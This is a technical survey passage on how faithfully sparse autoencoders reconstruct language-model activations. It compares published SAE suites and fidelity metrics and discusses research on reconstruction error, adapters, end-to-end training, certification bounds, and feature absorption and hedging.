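*Qwen-Scope* gives no fidelity figures, such as FVU, explained variance or delta loss, for any of its SAEs. Its evidence comes from applications, such as a rule that flags a text as toxic whenever one of at most ten chosen latents is active. This rule reached an F1 score above 0.90 on English. F1 combines the share of toxic texts caught with the share of flagged texts that are toxic. The score shows that a few latents track toxicity well, but it is almost no evidence about reconstruction, because the rule ignores the decoder and all the other latents.

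The papers on Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen3-Instruct SAE report fidelity as plotted curves, which show trends across widths, layers and sites but don't give exact values for individual SAEs. Gemma Scope 2 plots the trade-off between L0 and fidelity for the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, the second-smallest of its five models.

Both DeepMind papers evaluate their SAEs by running the model on 2,048 excerpts of 1,024 tokens each (about two million tokens), excluding the special tokens that mark the start and end of a text. The excerpts come from the same distribution as the SAEs' training text, which favors the SAEs and is not available to outsiders. Llama Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE use public corpora, so anyone can repeat their measurements. In *Gemma Scope*, running the SAE and the language model with 16-bit instead of 32-bit numbers had a negligible effect on delta loss.

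Llama Scope's "explained variance" is not the same quantity as in the other papers. He and colleagues define it as

1 − ‖x − x̂‖² / ‖x‖²

which divides the error by the squared length of the activation instead of its variance. Averaged over tokens, the two denominators are related by

E‖x‖² = E‖x − x̄‖² + ‖x̄‖²

so the squared length is larger whenever the average activation x̄ is not zero. Suppose ‖x̄‖² happens to equal the variance. An SAE with an FVU of 37% then has an error of 0.37 times the variance, which is 18.5% of the average squared length. Its explained variance would be 63% by the usual definition and 81.5% by this one. Even an SAE that always outputs x̄, and so has learned nothing about any particular token, would score 50% instead of zero.

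Delisle and Tan therefore still provide the most comparable numbers for four of the suites. Their example SAEs from middle layers failed to reconstruct 27% to 38% of the variance outside PC1, the direction of greatest variance. These are single SAEs on different language models, so the figures can't be used to rank the suites.

### Width and L0

To isolate the effect of width, DeepMind trained residual-stream SAEs of different widths with matching sparsity penalties, after layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. Each width is double the previous one, from about 16,000 latents to about 524,000. In the 9B model, wider SAEs had a lower delta loss at the same L0.

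A wider SAE has more directions to choose from, so it is easier to find a few that fit a given activation. A narrow SAE might need one latent for dogs and another for small animals to approximate "terrier", while a wider one can use a single terrier latent and use the second active latent for something else. Because of this effect, called feature splitting, lower error at greater width does not prove that the SAE covers more of what the model represents. *Gemma Scope* also raises the possibility that wide SAEs use their extra latents for frequent combinations of features they already have. In the ladder, typical latents became active less often as width grew, which is consistent with their becoming more specialized.

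Raising L0 also reduces the error, because each additional active latent gives the decoder another direction to use. In the Gemma 2 SAEs, a higher L0 spreads the influence on the predicted token over more latents, especially in the residual stream. For the residual stream of Gemma 3 1B, McDougall and colleagues found that higher L0 and greater width both improved fidelity without much effect on automated interpretability scores, although latents that are active more often were slightly less interpretable.

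Gemma Scope has a cluster of latents active on a very large share of tokens. Delisle and Tan cite earlier work that found pairs of such latents pointing in opposite directions along PC1. McDougall and colleagues added a penalty on frequent latents, which eliminated every latent active on more than 10% of tokens. They do not report how much the penalty worsens reconstruction.

Averaged over all layers of Qwen3-1.7B, doubling L0 from 80 to 160 barely changed explained variance but generally reduced delta loss. The extra latents apparently recover parts of the activation that have little variance but still affect the model's predictions. Judged by explained variance alone, the sparser SAE would therefore look just as good.

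Greater width did not always help in that model either. At the same L0, attention SAEs with 65K latents restored the model's performance less reliably than those with 16K, and in layer 2 the 65K attention SAE had unusually low explained variance at both values of L0. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* suggests feature splitting and harder optimization as causes. Splitting alone cannot explain a worse reconstruction, because a 65K SAE could copy the 16K one and leave its other latents unused. A higher error therefore means that training missed a better solution. Both widths were trained on 5 billion tokens, whereas DeepMind trained its wider SAEs on at least twice as many tokens as its narrowest ones.

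### Why the same FVU costs more at some sites

In Gemma 2, FVU is roughly the same for the residual stream, attention and MLP SAEs, but delta loss is consistently higher for the residual stream. McDougall and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 3.

FVU divides the squared error by the variance at the same site, and the variance differs greatly between sites. A single attention module or MLP usually adds only a small amount to the residual stream. Suppose the residual stream has a variance of 100 and one MLP's output has a variance of 4. With an FVU of 20% at both sites, the squared error is 20 in the residual stream and 0.8 in the MLP output. The MLP's output is added to the stream, so its error enters the stream unchanged. Later layers therefore receive 25 times as much squared error when an SAE replaces the residual stream as when one replaces the MLP output.

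*Gemma Scope* conjectures that SAE errors do more damage in the residual stream because it is the only route by which earlier layers communicate with later ones. An error there affects everything the model has computed so far, whereas replacing one MLP's output with an SAE's reconstruction leaves the rest of the stream exact. The paper also points out that replacing the activation with its average does far more damage in the residual stream than in a single module.

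The Qwen3-Instruct SAEs show a different order, with attention SAEs damaging predictions more than residual-stream or MLP SAEs in both Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. The 4B results are especially hard to reconcile with FVU, because explained variance was high for the attention SAEs and notably low for the MLP SAEs in the intermediate layers, yet splicing in the MLP reconstructions did less harm.

The developers suggest that attention outputs carry relations between tokens, which are more spread out and harder to recover. That may be true, but a moderate error in one module's output should still be small compared with the whole stream. The two suites also take their attention activations from different places. DeepMind joins the outputs of the attention heads before the module's final matrix multiplication, while the Qwen3-Instruct SAEs use the result after it. Because the suites also differ in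 language model, training text and training procedure, it is still unclear whether the disagreement comes from the models or from the SAEs. Until someone tests both suites' methods on one model, it is safer to measure delta loss at the site in question than to infer it from FVU.

Replacing an MLP's whole computation is harder than reconstructing its output. In Gemma 2 2B, transcoders raised the loss more than MLP-output SAEs with the same L0. Earlier work on GPT-2 found the reverse. The possible reasons listed in *Gemma Scope* are differences in model architecture, differences in SAE design and training, and an error in one of the implementations.

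### Depth and position in the text

The trade-off between L0 and fidelity changes smoothly across the layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, but not across those of Qwen3-1.7B. Qwen3-1.7B's residual-stream and MLP SAEs preserve most of the model's performance in layers 0 and 1, do much worse in layers 2 to 4, and improve gradually from layer 5 to layer 27. The developers propose that layers 2 to 4 are a transitional stage in which the model combines simple local features into more complex ones.

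Massive activations, which also begin in the early layers, are another possible cause that the developers did not test. *Qwen-Scope* reports that they occur most often in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. It describes filtering them out of the training data, but the Qwen3-Instruct paper does not. An SAE that reconstructs the first token badly can disrupt every later token that attends to it. Measuring delta loss with the first token left untouched would help separate the two explanations.

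Fidelity also depends on how far into a text a token is. For middle-layer SAEs with 131K latents on Gemma 2 9B, reconstruction error is close to zero on the first token and rises steeply over the next few. What happens then depends on the site:

- In attention outputs, the error keeps rising but is nearly flat after about 100 tokens.
- In MLP outputs, it peaks at around the tenth token and then declines slightly.
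- In the residual stream, it keeps rising and levels off more slowly.

*Gemma Scope* suggests that attention does more computation when there is more earlier text, while much of the computation in MLPs handles short local patterns. Delta loss is too noisy to show a clear trend by position, although it also seems slightly lower for the first few tokens.

### From base models to instruction-tuned models

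Most released SAEs were trained on base models, but many researchers want to study the chat versions. In 2024, DeepMind tested whether SAEs trained on a base model also work on its chat version. It trained comparison SAEs on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, at layers 9, 20 and 31, and had that model write 1,024 responses to user prompts. It then reconstructed the activations from those responses with both the base-model SAEs and the comparison SAEs.

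Splicing in the base-model SAEs raised the loss almost as little as splicing in the ones made for the chat model, but the gap in FVU was larger. *Gemma Scope* hypothesizes that instruction tuning mostly changes how strongly the model uses features it already had, and adds some chat-specific features that have little effect on the next token. This would explain both results, because a base-model SAE would miss the new features, which would raise FVU but barely affect the predictions. If so, low delta loss is weak evidence that base-model SAEs are adequate for studying what instruction tuning added.

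The comparison was also a weaker test of the base-model SAEs than it sounds. DeepMind trained the chat-model SAEs on ordinary pretraining documents with the chat format's markers added, so neither kind of SAE was trained on real conversations. It also left out the markers that open the user's turn, because their activations have much larger norms than others and are identical in every document. The close match in delta loss and the moderate gap in FVU therefore don't show how much training an SAE on real responses would help.

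Splicing a base-model SAE into the chat model sometimes lowered the loss on user prompts. Instruction tuning trains a model to write good responses but does not train it to stay good at predicting what users will type, so a distortion can improve those predictions by accident. Delta loss is therefore a poor measure of fidelity on prompts. Rescaling the chat model's activations to the average length of the base model's lowered L0 but made the overall trade-off very slightly worse.

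For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues had the instruction-tuned models answer user prompts from two public collections, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M, then fine-tuned the finished base-model SAEs on the resulting activations. Starting from the base-model SAEs speeds up training and keeps the two sets of latents comparable, so researchers can look for what changed between the base and chat models. Every SAE in the suite has a fine-tuned counterpart, but *Gemma Scope 2* reports no fidelity results for these counterparts, so it is unclear how much fine-tuning improves on reusing the base-model SAEs.

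Qwen3-Instruct SAE instead trains on instruction-tuned models from the start, but it uses text from FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and measures fidelity on held-out pages from the same collection. Its figures therefore show how well the SAEs reconstruct a chat model's activations on web text, while their performance on conversations is untested.

### Benchmark scores with an SAE in place

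Delta loss is an average over all tokens, and most tokens in ordinary text are easy to predict. Suppose an SAE leaves 99% of tokens unaffected and raises the loss by 5 on the remaining 1%. The average rises by only 0.05, but the probability of the correct token falls by a factor of about 150 on the affected tokens. If those tokens are the answers to factual or mathematical questions, a benchmark of such questions would show the damage much more clearly than delta loss does.

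The papers on Gemma Scope, Gemma Scope 2, Qwen-Scope and Qwen3-Instruct SAE do not report this test. *Qwen-Scope* does include scores on standard benchmarks such as MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, but they come from models run without an SAE. Deng and colleagues used SAE latents to guide the models' training, then checked whether that training had harmed the models' abilities. The scores therefore do not measure how well the SAEs reconstruct activations.

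## What does the reconstruction error contain, and can it be reduced?

Gurnee (2024), in *SAE reconstruction errors are empirically pathological*, found that reconstruction errors did much more damage in GPT-2 small than random noise of the same size, which would have little effect on a language model.

### Reconstruction errors compared with random noise

Gurnee replaced each activation first with its SAE reconstruction and then with a random vector at the same distance from the activation, measuring the KL divergence from the model's original predictions each time. For SAEs on the residual stream, the KL divergence was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstruction as with the random vector, depending on the layer, and the increase in loss was two to four times as large. For SAEs on attention outputs, the ratio of KL divergences was only 0.9 to 1.7.

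Shrinkage was a plausible cause of the damage, because these SAEs produced reconstructions that were too short. But when Gurnee kept each activation's direction and changed only its length to match the reconstruction's, the KL divergence was almost zero. Stretching the reconstructions to the correct length made them slightly worse. The damage therefore came from errors in the reconstructions' direction.

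When Gurnee replaced the activation of a single token, the reconstruction's KL divergence on that token was still more than twice the random vector's. The gap therefore can't come only from SAE errors on neighboring tokens resembling each other and adding up while random errors cancel. On many tokens the reconstruction did about as much damage as a typical random vector, and on many others it did far more.

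The correlation between a token's frequency and its gap was about zero. The 20 tokens with the largest average gap looked rare, which suggested that SAEs fail on rare inputs, but Gurnee, in reply to a comment, called this pattern mostly an illusion. An average over a few occurrences is noisy, so rare tokens tend to appear at both the top and the bottom of such a ranking. The best predictor of a large gap at one layer was a large gap at other layers, so some tokens in context are hard to reconstruct throughout the network.

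### Was random noise a fair baseline?

Several commenters doubted that it was. One argued that later layers read an activation along particular directions, and that a random vector in a space of hundreds of dimensions is nearly perpendicular to all of them. An SAE that had found the right directions but got some strengths slightly wrong would concentrate its error along those directions, so large damage could be a sign of a good dictionary. Gurnee replied that almost every reconstruction should then be an outlier compared with random vectors, and many were not.

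The original post listed a related explanation, that activations do not fill their space evenly. Suppose an activation has 1,000 dimensions but the model uses only 500 of them. A random error of the same length as the SAE's puts about half of its squared length into the unused dimensions, while the SAE's error lies almost entirely in the used ones. If KL divergence grows with the squared length of the error in the used dimensions, the SAE's error raises it about twice as much. The ratio would be 4.5 if the model used about 22% of the dimensions.

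Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, repeated the experiment and confirmed the gap. They then replaced the random direction with the difference between two other activations, either both real or both random vectors with the same covariance as real ones. They avoided the direction from the activation being tested to another activation, because moving that way also subtracts part of the original, which does extra damage.

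With these baselines, most of the gap disappeared. At layer 6, perturbations based on the random vectors with matched covariance produced almost the same average KL divergence as the reconstructions, across SAEs with different L0. The match was worse at some other layers, and Lee and Heimersheim did not explain why.

In GPT-2 small, then, an SAE's error is roughly as harmful as an equally large change in a direction along which real activations vary. This is weaker than Gurnee's original conclusion, but it still means the error is not harmless. Neither study tested the SAEs that most researchers now download, which are for larger models.

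### A matrix can predict about half of the error

Gao and colleagues found that squared error falls toward a constant above zero as SAEs become wider. If that trend continues, even a very wide SAE would fail to reconstruct part of the activations. Researchers call the missing part "dark matter", although Shi and colleagues point out that different papers use the name for different quantities.

Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, looked for structure in the error. They used SAEs from Gemma Scope and Llama Scope and about 247,000 activations, leaving out the first 200 tokens of each text because those are easier to reconstruct. With e = x − x̂ for the reconstruction error, they fitted a matrix B and a vector a so that

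Bx ≈ e

a · x ≈ ‖e‖²

plus constant terms. They fitted both on 150,000 activations and tested them on the rest.

The matrix explained 15% to 72% of the variance in the error, typically about half. The vector explained 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length across models, layers, widths and sparsity levels. The length was less predictable in the first and last few layers. Outside the first few layers, simpler predictors such as the token's identity, the number of active latents or the activation's own length did much worse.

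This is surprising because training should already have removed structure that one matrix can capture. The matrix B also did more than correct for shrinkage. Gemma Scope's reconstructions are about 10% too short, and if B only corrected for that, Bx would point almost exactly along x. But the cosine similarity between Bx and x was only about 0.5.

Adding Bx to the reconstruction would reduce the error but would not help explain the activation. B reads every number in x, so its output does not come with a short list of active latents. Its use is to split the error into two parts:

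linear error = Bx

nonlinear error = e − Bx

If an SAE has an FVU of 20% and B predicts half of the error's variance, the nonlinear error accounts for an FVU of about 10%.

At a fixed L0, wider SAEs had less linear error, but their nonlinear error stayed about constant in layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B. In the other layers that Engels and colleagues examined, nonlinear error fell somewhat with width, though there were few SAEs to compare. Raising L0 reduced the nonlinear error. If the trend in the middle layers continues, widening an SAE without raising L0 will never remove this error.

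### Unlearned features and introduced error

To explain these results, Engels and colleagues proposed that an activation is a sparse sum of features plus a remainder:

x = w₁y₁ + w₂y₂ + … + wₙyₙ + dense(x)

Here yᵢ is a feature's direction and wᵢ its strength, which is usually zero. The term dense(x) stands for anything that a few directions cannot represent, such as noise or features without a fixed direction. An SAE with m latents learns approximate versions of the m most common features. Its error then has three sources:

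e = unlearned features + dense(x) + introduced error

The introduced error comes from features that the SAE has learned but represents with slightly wrong directions or strengths.

Suppose there are three perpendicular features, so that x = (w₁, w₂, w₃), and the SAE has no latent for the third. The error is (0, 0, w₃). A matrix that copies the third coordinate of x and deletes the others predicts this error perfectly, so an unlearned feature produces linear error. Now suppose the SAE has a latent for the first feature but sets it to zero whenever w₁ is below 0.5. The first coordinate of the error then equals w₁ when w₁ is below 0.5 and zero otherwise. No straight line fits that pattern, so this kind of mistake produces mostly nonlinear error.

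The same picture explains why the error's length is predictable. If each unlearned feature is either absent or present with a fixed strength sᵢ, the squared length of the error is the sum of sᵢ² over the features present. If a is the sum of sᵢyᵢ over all the unlearned features, then a · x equals this squared length. Real features vary in strength and are not quite perpendicular, so the prediction is only approximate.

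Engels and colleagues tested the method on artificial activations whose features they knew. They used an SAE's own reconstructions as the activations and hid some of its latents. They then added noise before the SAE to imitate the dense part, and after it to imitate the introduced error. Their estimates of these two parts correlated with the added noise at 0.98 and 0.90, respectively. But when they built activations from random directions, the method failed even without noise. Its success therefore depends on real features being arranged much like SAE latents, which is hard to check.

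Shi and colleagues likewise treat the dense part as a hypothesis and note that nobody has identified it in a trained model. They add that curved features need more and more latents for a close approximation, but that this alone does not prove the error has a floor above zero. Gao and colleagues' constant could have other causes, including imperfect training.

### Is the nonlinear error different in kind?

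Engels and colleagues trained separate SAEs on the linear and nonlinear parts of the error from a 16K Gemma Scope SAE for Gemma 2 9B. The two parts were about the same size. The SAE for the linear part had an FVU of 0.54, compared with 0.59 for the nonlinear part. Its latents also scored about five percentage points higher on automated interpretability.

Both differences fit the idea that the linear part contains more unlearned features, but they are small. An SAE could still explain 41% of the variance in the supposedly nonlinear part. The split is best treated as a rough separation of missing features from mistakes.

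The nonlinear part of the error also hurts the language model's performance. When Engels and colleagues added either the linear or the nonlinear part back to the reconstruction, the model regained lost performance roughly in proportion to that part's size, with perhaps a slightly larger effect for the linear part.

The mix of linear and nonlinear error also depends on the SAE's training text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that SAEs trained on medical text left a smaller and more nonlinear error on medical text than the Gemma Scope SAEs did.

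### Why larger SAEs fail on the same tokens

Engels and colleagues also compared SAEs of different widths token by token, at layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B and an L0 of about 60. Multiplying a small SAE's squared error by a single constant predicted a larger SAE's squared error well, although less accurately as the difference in width grew. The larger SAE mostly had high error on the same tokens as the small one.

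Their model of the error explains this. A wider SAE learns more of the features that a narrower one misses, but the dense part and the introduced error stay about the same on each token. In a sample of 100 tokens, the linear error shrank with width while the nonlinear error barely changed. So if a 16K SAE reconstructs an important token badly, a wider one with the same L0 probably won't fix it.

In some models the error is even more concentrated. *Deep Latents, Long Memory* (2026) found that fewer than one token in a thousand, all with massive activations, accounted for essentially all of the squared error in layers 6 to 15 of Qwen3-8B.

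### Searching for better coefficients

An SAE's encoder computes all its coefficients in a single step, so some of the error could come from poorly chosen coefficients. Engels and colleagues tested this by keeping the decoder and replacing the encoder with gradient pursuit, a greedy search for a good set of latents and coefficients. The search used the same number of active latents on each token as the original SAE.

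The greedy search reduced total FVU by only 3–5% and hardly changed the nonlinear error. Engels and colleagues suggest that it mainly corrected easy mistakes such as shrinkage. A greedy search can miss the best solution, but the gain was so small that most of the error probably comes from the dictionary and the limit on active latents, so a better encoder could not remove it.

The outputs of SAEs elsewhere in the network contain a little more of the missing information. Those from the preceding residual stream, attention module and MLP each explained 4% to 14% of the nonlinear error and at most about 10% of the total error. They could help trace computations through several layers, but most of the error remains unexplained.

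### Adapting the language model to the SAE

Instead of improving the reconstruction, one can change the layers that receive it. Chen, Engels and Tegmark (2025), in *Low-Rank Adapting Models for Sparse Autoencoders*, did this with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a cheap way to fine-tune a large model. LoRA leaves each weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

Wx becomes Wx + ABx

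If W has 2,000 rows and 2,000 columns, it contains four million numbers. With a rank of 64, A has 64 columns and B has 64 rows, so together they contain only 256,000. Training leaves the SAE unchanged and adjusts A and B to minimize the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and those of the adapted model with the SAE in place.

Training the adapters on 15 million tokens reduced delta loss for Gemma Scope SAEs by 30% to 55%, to between 0.01 and 0.17. The percentage reduction was largest for SAEs with few active latents and for the larger language models. Chen and colleagues did not train the adapters to convergence, so longer training might reduce delta loss further.

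They also ran the benchmark test missing from the suites' own papers. The table gives MMLU accuracy, with standard errors of 0.3 to 0.4 points.

| Model | Original | With SAE | With SAE and adapters | With adapters only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 49.3% | 44.2% | 45.8% | 50.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 70.0% | 64.2% | 65.7% | 68.8% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72.1% | 70.9% | 71.3% | 72.7% |

A single SAE lowered the scores of the two smaller models by five to six percentage points, and the adapters recovered between a quarter and a third of that drop. On HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion, they recovered 29% to 45% of the drop.

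The adapters cannot make the Gemma Scope SAEs more faithful. Chen and colleagues adapted only the layers after the SAE, to keep its L0 the same, so the SAE receives the same activations, activates the same latents and makes the same reconstruction error as before. If it maps two different activations to the same reconstruction, the later layers cannot recover the difference from that reconstruction, however well they have adapted.

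The adapters can correct regular distortions. If the reconstruction is always too short in some direction, the next layer can learn to give that direction more weight. Adapting only the layer directly after the SAE achieved 88% of the improvement from adapting all the later layers, which suggests that the correction is fairly simple. However, adaptation increased the loss on 37% of tokens.

The adapted model could have reached the right predictions through different internal computations. To check this, Chen and colleagues compared its later-layer activations with those of the original model, and found that the adapters brought them slightly closer. This supports their claim that the model with an SAE and adapters approximates the original better than the model with an SAE alone. But a researcher who wants to know what the SAE has captured should measure it without the adapters. In their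 TopK SAE experiments, Chen and colleagues also adapted layers before the SAE, which changed the activations that the SAE was reconstructing.

### Training the SAE on the model's predictions

The other repair changes the SAE and keeps the language model fixed. An *end-to-end* SAE trains on the KL divergence between the model's original predictions and its predictions with the reconstruction spliced in, instead of on squared error. This rewards the SAE for preserving whatever affects the output, including parts of the activation with little variance.

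The main drawback of end-to-end training is the compute it requires. Ordinary SAE training can use stored activations, but end-to-end training has to run each batch forward through the rest of the language model and then pass gradients back. Chen and colleagues compared it with an ordinary TopK SAE plus adapters on Gemma 2 2B, whose original loss was 2.476. The TopK SAE with adapters reached a loss of 2.57 in about 12 hours, and the end-to-end SAE took 243 hours.

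On Llama-3.2-1B, however, the end-to-end SAE eventually reached a lower loss, 2.67 compared with 2.70. It had not converged on either model, and Chen and colleagues did not tune its learning rate, so the difference in speed may be smaller with better settings.

*Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) describes a way to combine the two objectives with less compute. The SAE trains on squared error for the first 95% of its 500 million tokens. For the last 25 million, the loss also includes the KL divergence, scaled to keep the total about the same size. Only this final stage needs gradients from the language model, so they are computed for one-twentieth as many tokens. The experiments cover SAEs with 65K latents for Gemma 2 2B at four sparsity levels and one SAE for Pythia-160M.

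Since the language model stays the same, a lower KL divergence means that the new reconstruction is a better substitute for the original activation, but not necessarily that the SAE describes the activation better. Suppose two features both make the token "Paris" more likely. An SAE could leave out one and double the other, and the predictions would barely change, so its KL divergence would be very low despite both errors.

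This happens in GPT-2, where Lee and Heimersheim found that end-to-end SAEs had large reconstruction errors that caused little KL divergence in the model's output. When they extended the errors in the same direction, the KL divergence stayed low up to a length of about 50 and then rose steeply. For comparison, two activations in that layer are about 82 apart on average.

Moving an activation along a latent's decoder direction changed the model's output no more for end-to-end SAEs than for ordinary ones, and the purely end-to-end design had the weakest effect. Lee and Heimersheim say the comparison may not be entirely fair because it used SAEs with similar L0, and end-to-end SAEs preserve more of the model's performance at the same L0.

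Keeping squared error in the objective, as the short fine-tuning recipe does, discourages the SAE from lowering KL divergence by moving its reconstructions away from the original activations. Anyone using a fine-tuned SAE should therefore check that its FVU has not risen while its KL divergence fell.

### Splicing in several SAEs at once

Researchers who trace a computation through the network often want SAEs at several layers, and the errors then build up quickly. Chen and colleagues spliced Llama Scope SAEs into Llama-3.1-8B and measured the loss with and without adapters:

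| SAEs in place | Loss without adapters | Loss with adapters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 | 2.25 |
| 3 | 3.55 | 2.45 |
| 7 | 7.83 | 2.78 |
| 15 | 11.00 | 5.78 |

The model was nearly useless with seven SAEs and no adapters. Each SAE after the first receives activations distorted by errors from earlier SAEs, and it was never trained on activations like these.

In *ReSAE*, Poduval, Yeung and colleagues (2026) try to avoid this without changing the language model. They fit a linear map from one selected layer to the next and train the later layer's SAE only on what the map fails to predict. To reconstruct the later layer, they apply the map to the earlier layer's reconstruction and add that SAE's output.

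In Pythia-1.4B, the new SAEs explained less variance than ordinary ones at every sparsity level (78–86% compared with 82–90%), but the model's loss was lower with the new SAEs when each SAE received undistorted activations. When the SAEs ran one after another, the new ones were worse with very few active latents and better with 160 or 320. In Gemma 2 9B, replacing four to seven layers in sequence raised the loss by 0.74–1.09 with the new SAEs, compared with 1.59–2.37 with ordinary ones.

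Poduval and colleagues conclude that their SAEs use less capacity on information that layers only pass along. The comparison slightly favors the new design, because each later reconstruction also draws on the latents active at the earlier selected layers. Ordinary SAEs usually did better on the SAEBench test that deletes latents to remove a misleading association from a classifier. Like end-to-end training, the method requires new SAEs, so it doesn't improve existing suites.

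### Certifying a spliced model

Since none of these repairs eliminates the error, a researcher still has to decide whether a particular spliced model is close enough to the original. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, propose a statistical test for this. It uses the spliced model to derive an upper limit on the original model's average loss, which holds with 95% probability:

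original loss ≤ spliced loss + loss gap + Δ × mismatch rate + sampling margin

The loss gap is the average absolute difference between the two models' losses on the same passage. The mismatch rate is the share of new passages that need a latent that never appeared in an earlier calibration sample. Δ is the largest possible difference in loss. Mixing every prediction half and half with a uniform guess over the vocabulary keeps Δ finite. The sampling margin shrinks as the test set grows.

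An SAE passes if the limit is below 16.97 bits, the loss of a model that guesses uniformly. The table gives results for Llama-3-8B with an SAE at one layer at a time. Losses are in bits, and the last column leaves out the sampling margin. Without an SAE, the model has a loss of 5.29 and a HellaSwag accuracy of 63.4%.

| Layer | Loss with SAE | Same top prediction as original | HellaSwag accuracy | Upper limit on original loss |
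|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15.7 | 0.8% | 27.3% | 26.29 |
| 12 | 12.1 | 14.7% | 30.6% | 19.32 |
| 16 | 10.7 | 18.1% | 40.3% | 17.05 |
| 20 | 8.7 | 36.2% | 44.1% | 12.52 |
| 24 | 7.9 | 46.6% | 54.1% | 10.72 |
| 30 | 6.2 | 67.0% | 58.2% | 7.17 |

The SAEs at layers 4 to 16 fail however large the test set is, while those from layer 20 onward can pass. To see why, Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal followed the effect of each error through the next few layers. Early SAEs did more damage immediately, and the layers that followed amplified it, while the damage from late SAEs started small and barely grew. The difference between layers was much smaller in GPT-2 small.

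These figures probably make the Llama SAEs look worse than they are. Their developers trained them with 192 active latents per token, but Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal kept only 64 so that the number would be the same for all three language models in the study. With 128 active latents, the layer 30 SAE needed about 1,000 test passages to pass a stricter version of the test, compared with about 5,000 with 64.

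The test is also easy to pass. Splicing usually raises the loss, and the limit includes that increase twice, once in the spliced loss and once in the loss gap. Apart from smaller terms, the limit equals the original loss plus twice the gap. For Llama-3-8B, 5.29 plus twice the gap stays below 16.97 as long as the gap is less than 5.8 bits. An SAE could therefore pass while making the typical probability of the correct token more than 30 times smaller.

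The SAE at layer 20 can pass even though the spliced model's top prediction matches the original's on only 36% of tokens. The SAE tested on Gemma-2B passed with few test passages, but splicing it in lowered HellaSwag accuracy from 54.7% to 45.5%. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal limit their claim to average predictive behavior, and note that testing the original model directly gives a tighter bound on its loss. A failed test is good evidence that an SAE has lost too much to replace the original activation. When an SAE passes, the loss gap and the share of matching predictions are more informative than the certificate.

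## Does a good reconstruction show that the true features were found?

A good reconstruction does not show that the true features were found. In the earlier hand-worked example, the merged latent reconstructed an activation perfectly but matched neither feature. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that when features tend to occur together, the same activations can be decomposed in substantively different ways.

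### Absorption

Suppose a language model has a feature for animals with the direction (1, 0) and a feature for dogs with the direction (0, 1). Every dog is an animal, so the activation on "dog" is (1, 1), while the activation on "cat" is (1, 0). Two dictionaries reconstruct both tokens exactly:

| Decoder directions | Active on "cat" | Active on "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) and (0, 1), the true features | Latent 1, at 1 | Latent 1, at 1, and latent 2, at 1 |
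| (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71) | Latent 1, at 1 | Latent 2, at 1.41 |

The second dictionary uses one latent for "dog" instead of two, and its coefficients add up to 1.41 instead of 2. Both dictionaries have zero reconstruction error, but a limit on active latents and an L1 penalty both favor the second. Its second latent stands for "dog plus animal", and its first is active on every animal except dogs. Researchers call this *absorption*. *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of a latent that seems to track US cities but is inactive on New York and Detroit, where latents for those cities are active instead.

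The decoder does not reveal the problem. In the example, the first latent's decoder direction is still exactly (1, 0), the true direction for animals, but its encoder must read along (1, −1) to get 1 for "cat" and 0 for "dog". Using this latent to find mentions of animals would miss every dog, and deleting the second latent to remove dogs would also remove the information that the token is about an animal.

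### Hedging

Absorption requires a latent for each of the two features. If the SAE is too narrow to have both latents, squared error causes a different problem. Suppose the SAE has a single latent for both the animal feature and the dog feature, and uses the same direction to encode and decode. Only the animal feature is active on 30% of tokens, both features are active on 10%, and neither is active on the rest.

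With the direction (1, 0), the SAE reconstructs the first group exactly and has a squared error of 1 on each dog, so the average error is 0.10. Tilting the latent to (0.96, 0.29) raises the error slightly on other animals but lowers it much more on dogs, and the average falls to 0.07. Training therefore pushes the latent toward a mixture of the two features, which Chanin and colleagues call *hedging*. They calculated the loss for these probabilities and found that a mixture minimizes it, with or without an L1 penalty.

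Correlation between two features is enough to cause hedging, even when neither implies the other. In trained SAEs with one latent, the latent contained a negative amount of the second feature when the two features tended not to occur together. When the features were independent, the latent was correct, but the decoder's constant vector included the second feature at its average strength.

| | Absorption | Hedging |
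|---|---|---|
| Cause | Pressure to use few active latents | Squared error |
| Relation between the features | One implies the other | Any correlation |
| Effect of width | Worse in wide SAEs | Worse in narrow SAEs |
| Effect on the general latent | Only the encoder changes | Encoder and decoder change together |

Chanin and colleagues also looked for hedging in Gemma 2 2B. They trained SAEs with 128 to 65,536 latents, then added 64 new latents to each and continued training. For comparison, they continued training a copy of each SAE without new latents. If the old latents had contained pieces of missing features, they should lose those pieces once the new latents represented those features. At every width, the old latents moved more along the new latents' directions than along random ones, and the effect was far stronger at widths of 4,096 and below.

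Most released SAEs are wider than that, so they should show less hedging and more absorption. Matryoshka training reduces absorption, but its inner blocks are in effect narrow SAEs, and Chanin and colleagues found that they show more hedging.

### What theory guarantees

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders*, derived the best weights for a simplified SAE with no biases, no sparsity penalty, and a decoder that is the transpose of its encoder. Let x be the list of true feature strengths and W the matrix whose columns are the features' directions, so that the activation is Wx. Cui and colleagues assume that superposed features form opposite pairs or polygons, as they did in the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. The squared error is then lowest when the encoder reads along the true directions, which gives the coefficients

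z = ReLU(WᵀWx)

The SAE's coefficients generally differ from the true feature strengths, x. In one of the paper's examples, the first feature has its own dimension, and the other two point in opposite directions along a second dimension. If the three features have strengths 0.5, 1.0 and 0.8, the activation is (0.5, 0.2) and the SAE's coefficients are 0.5, 0.2 and 0. The SAE reconstructs the activation exactly, but it gives the strongest feature a smaller coefficient than the first and treats the third as inactive.

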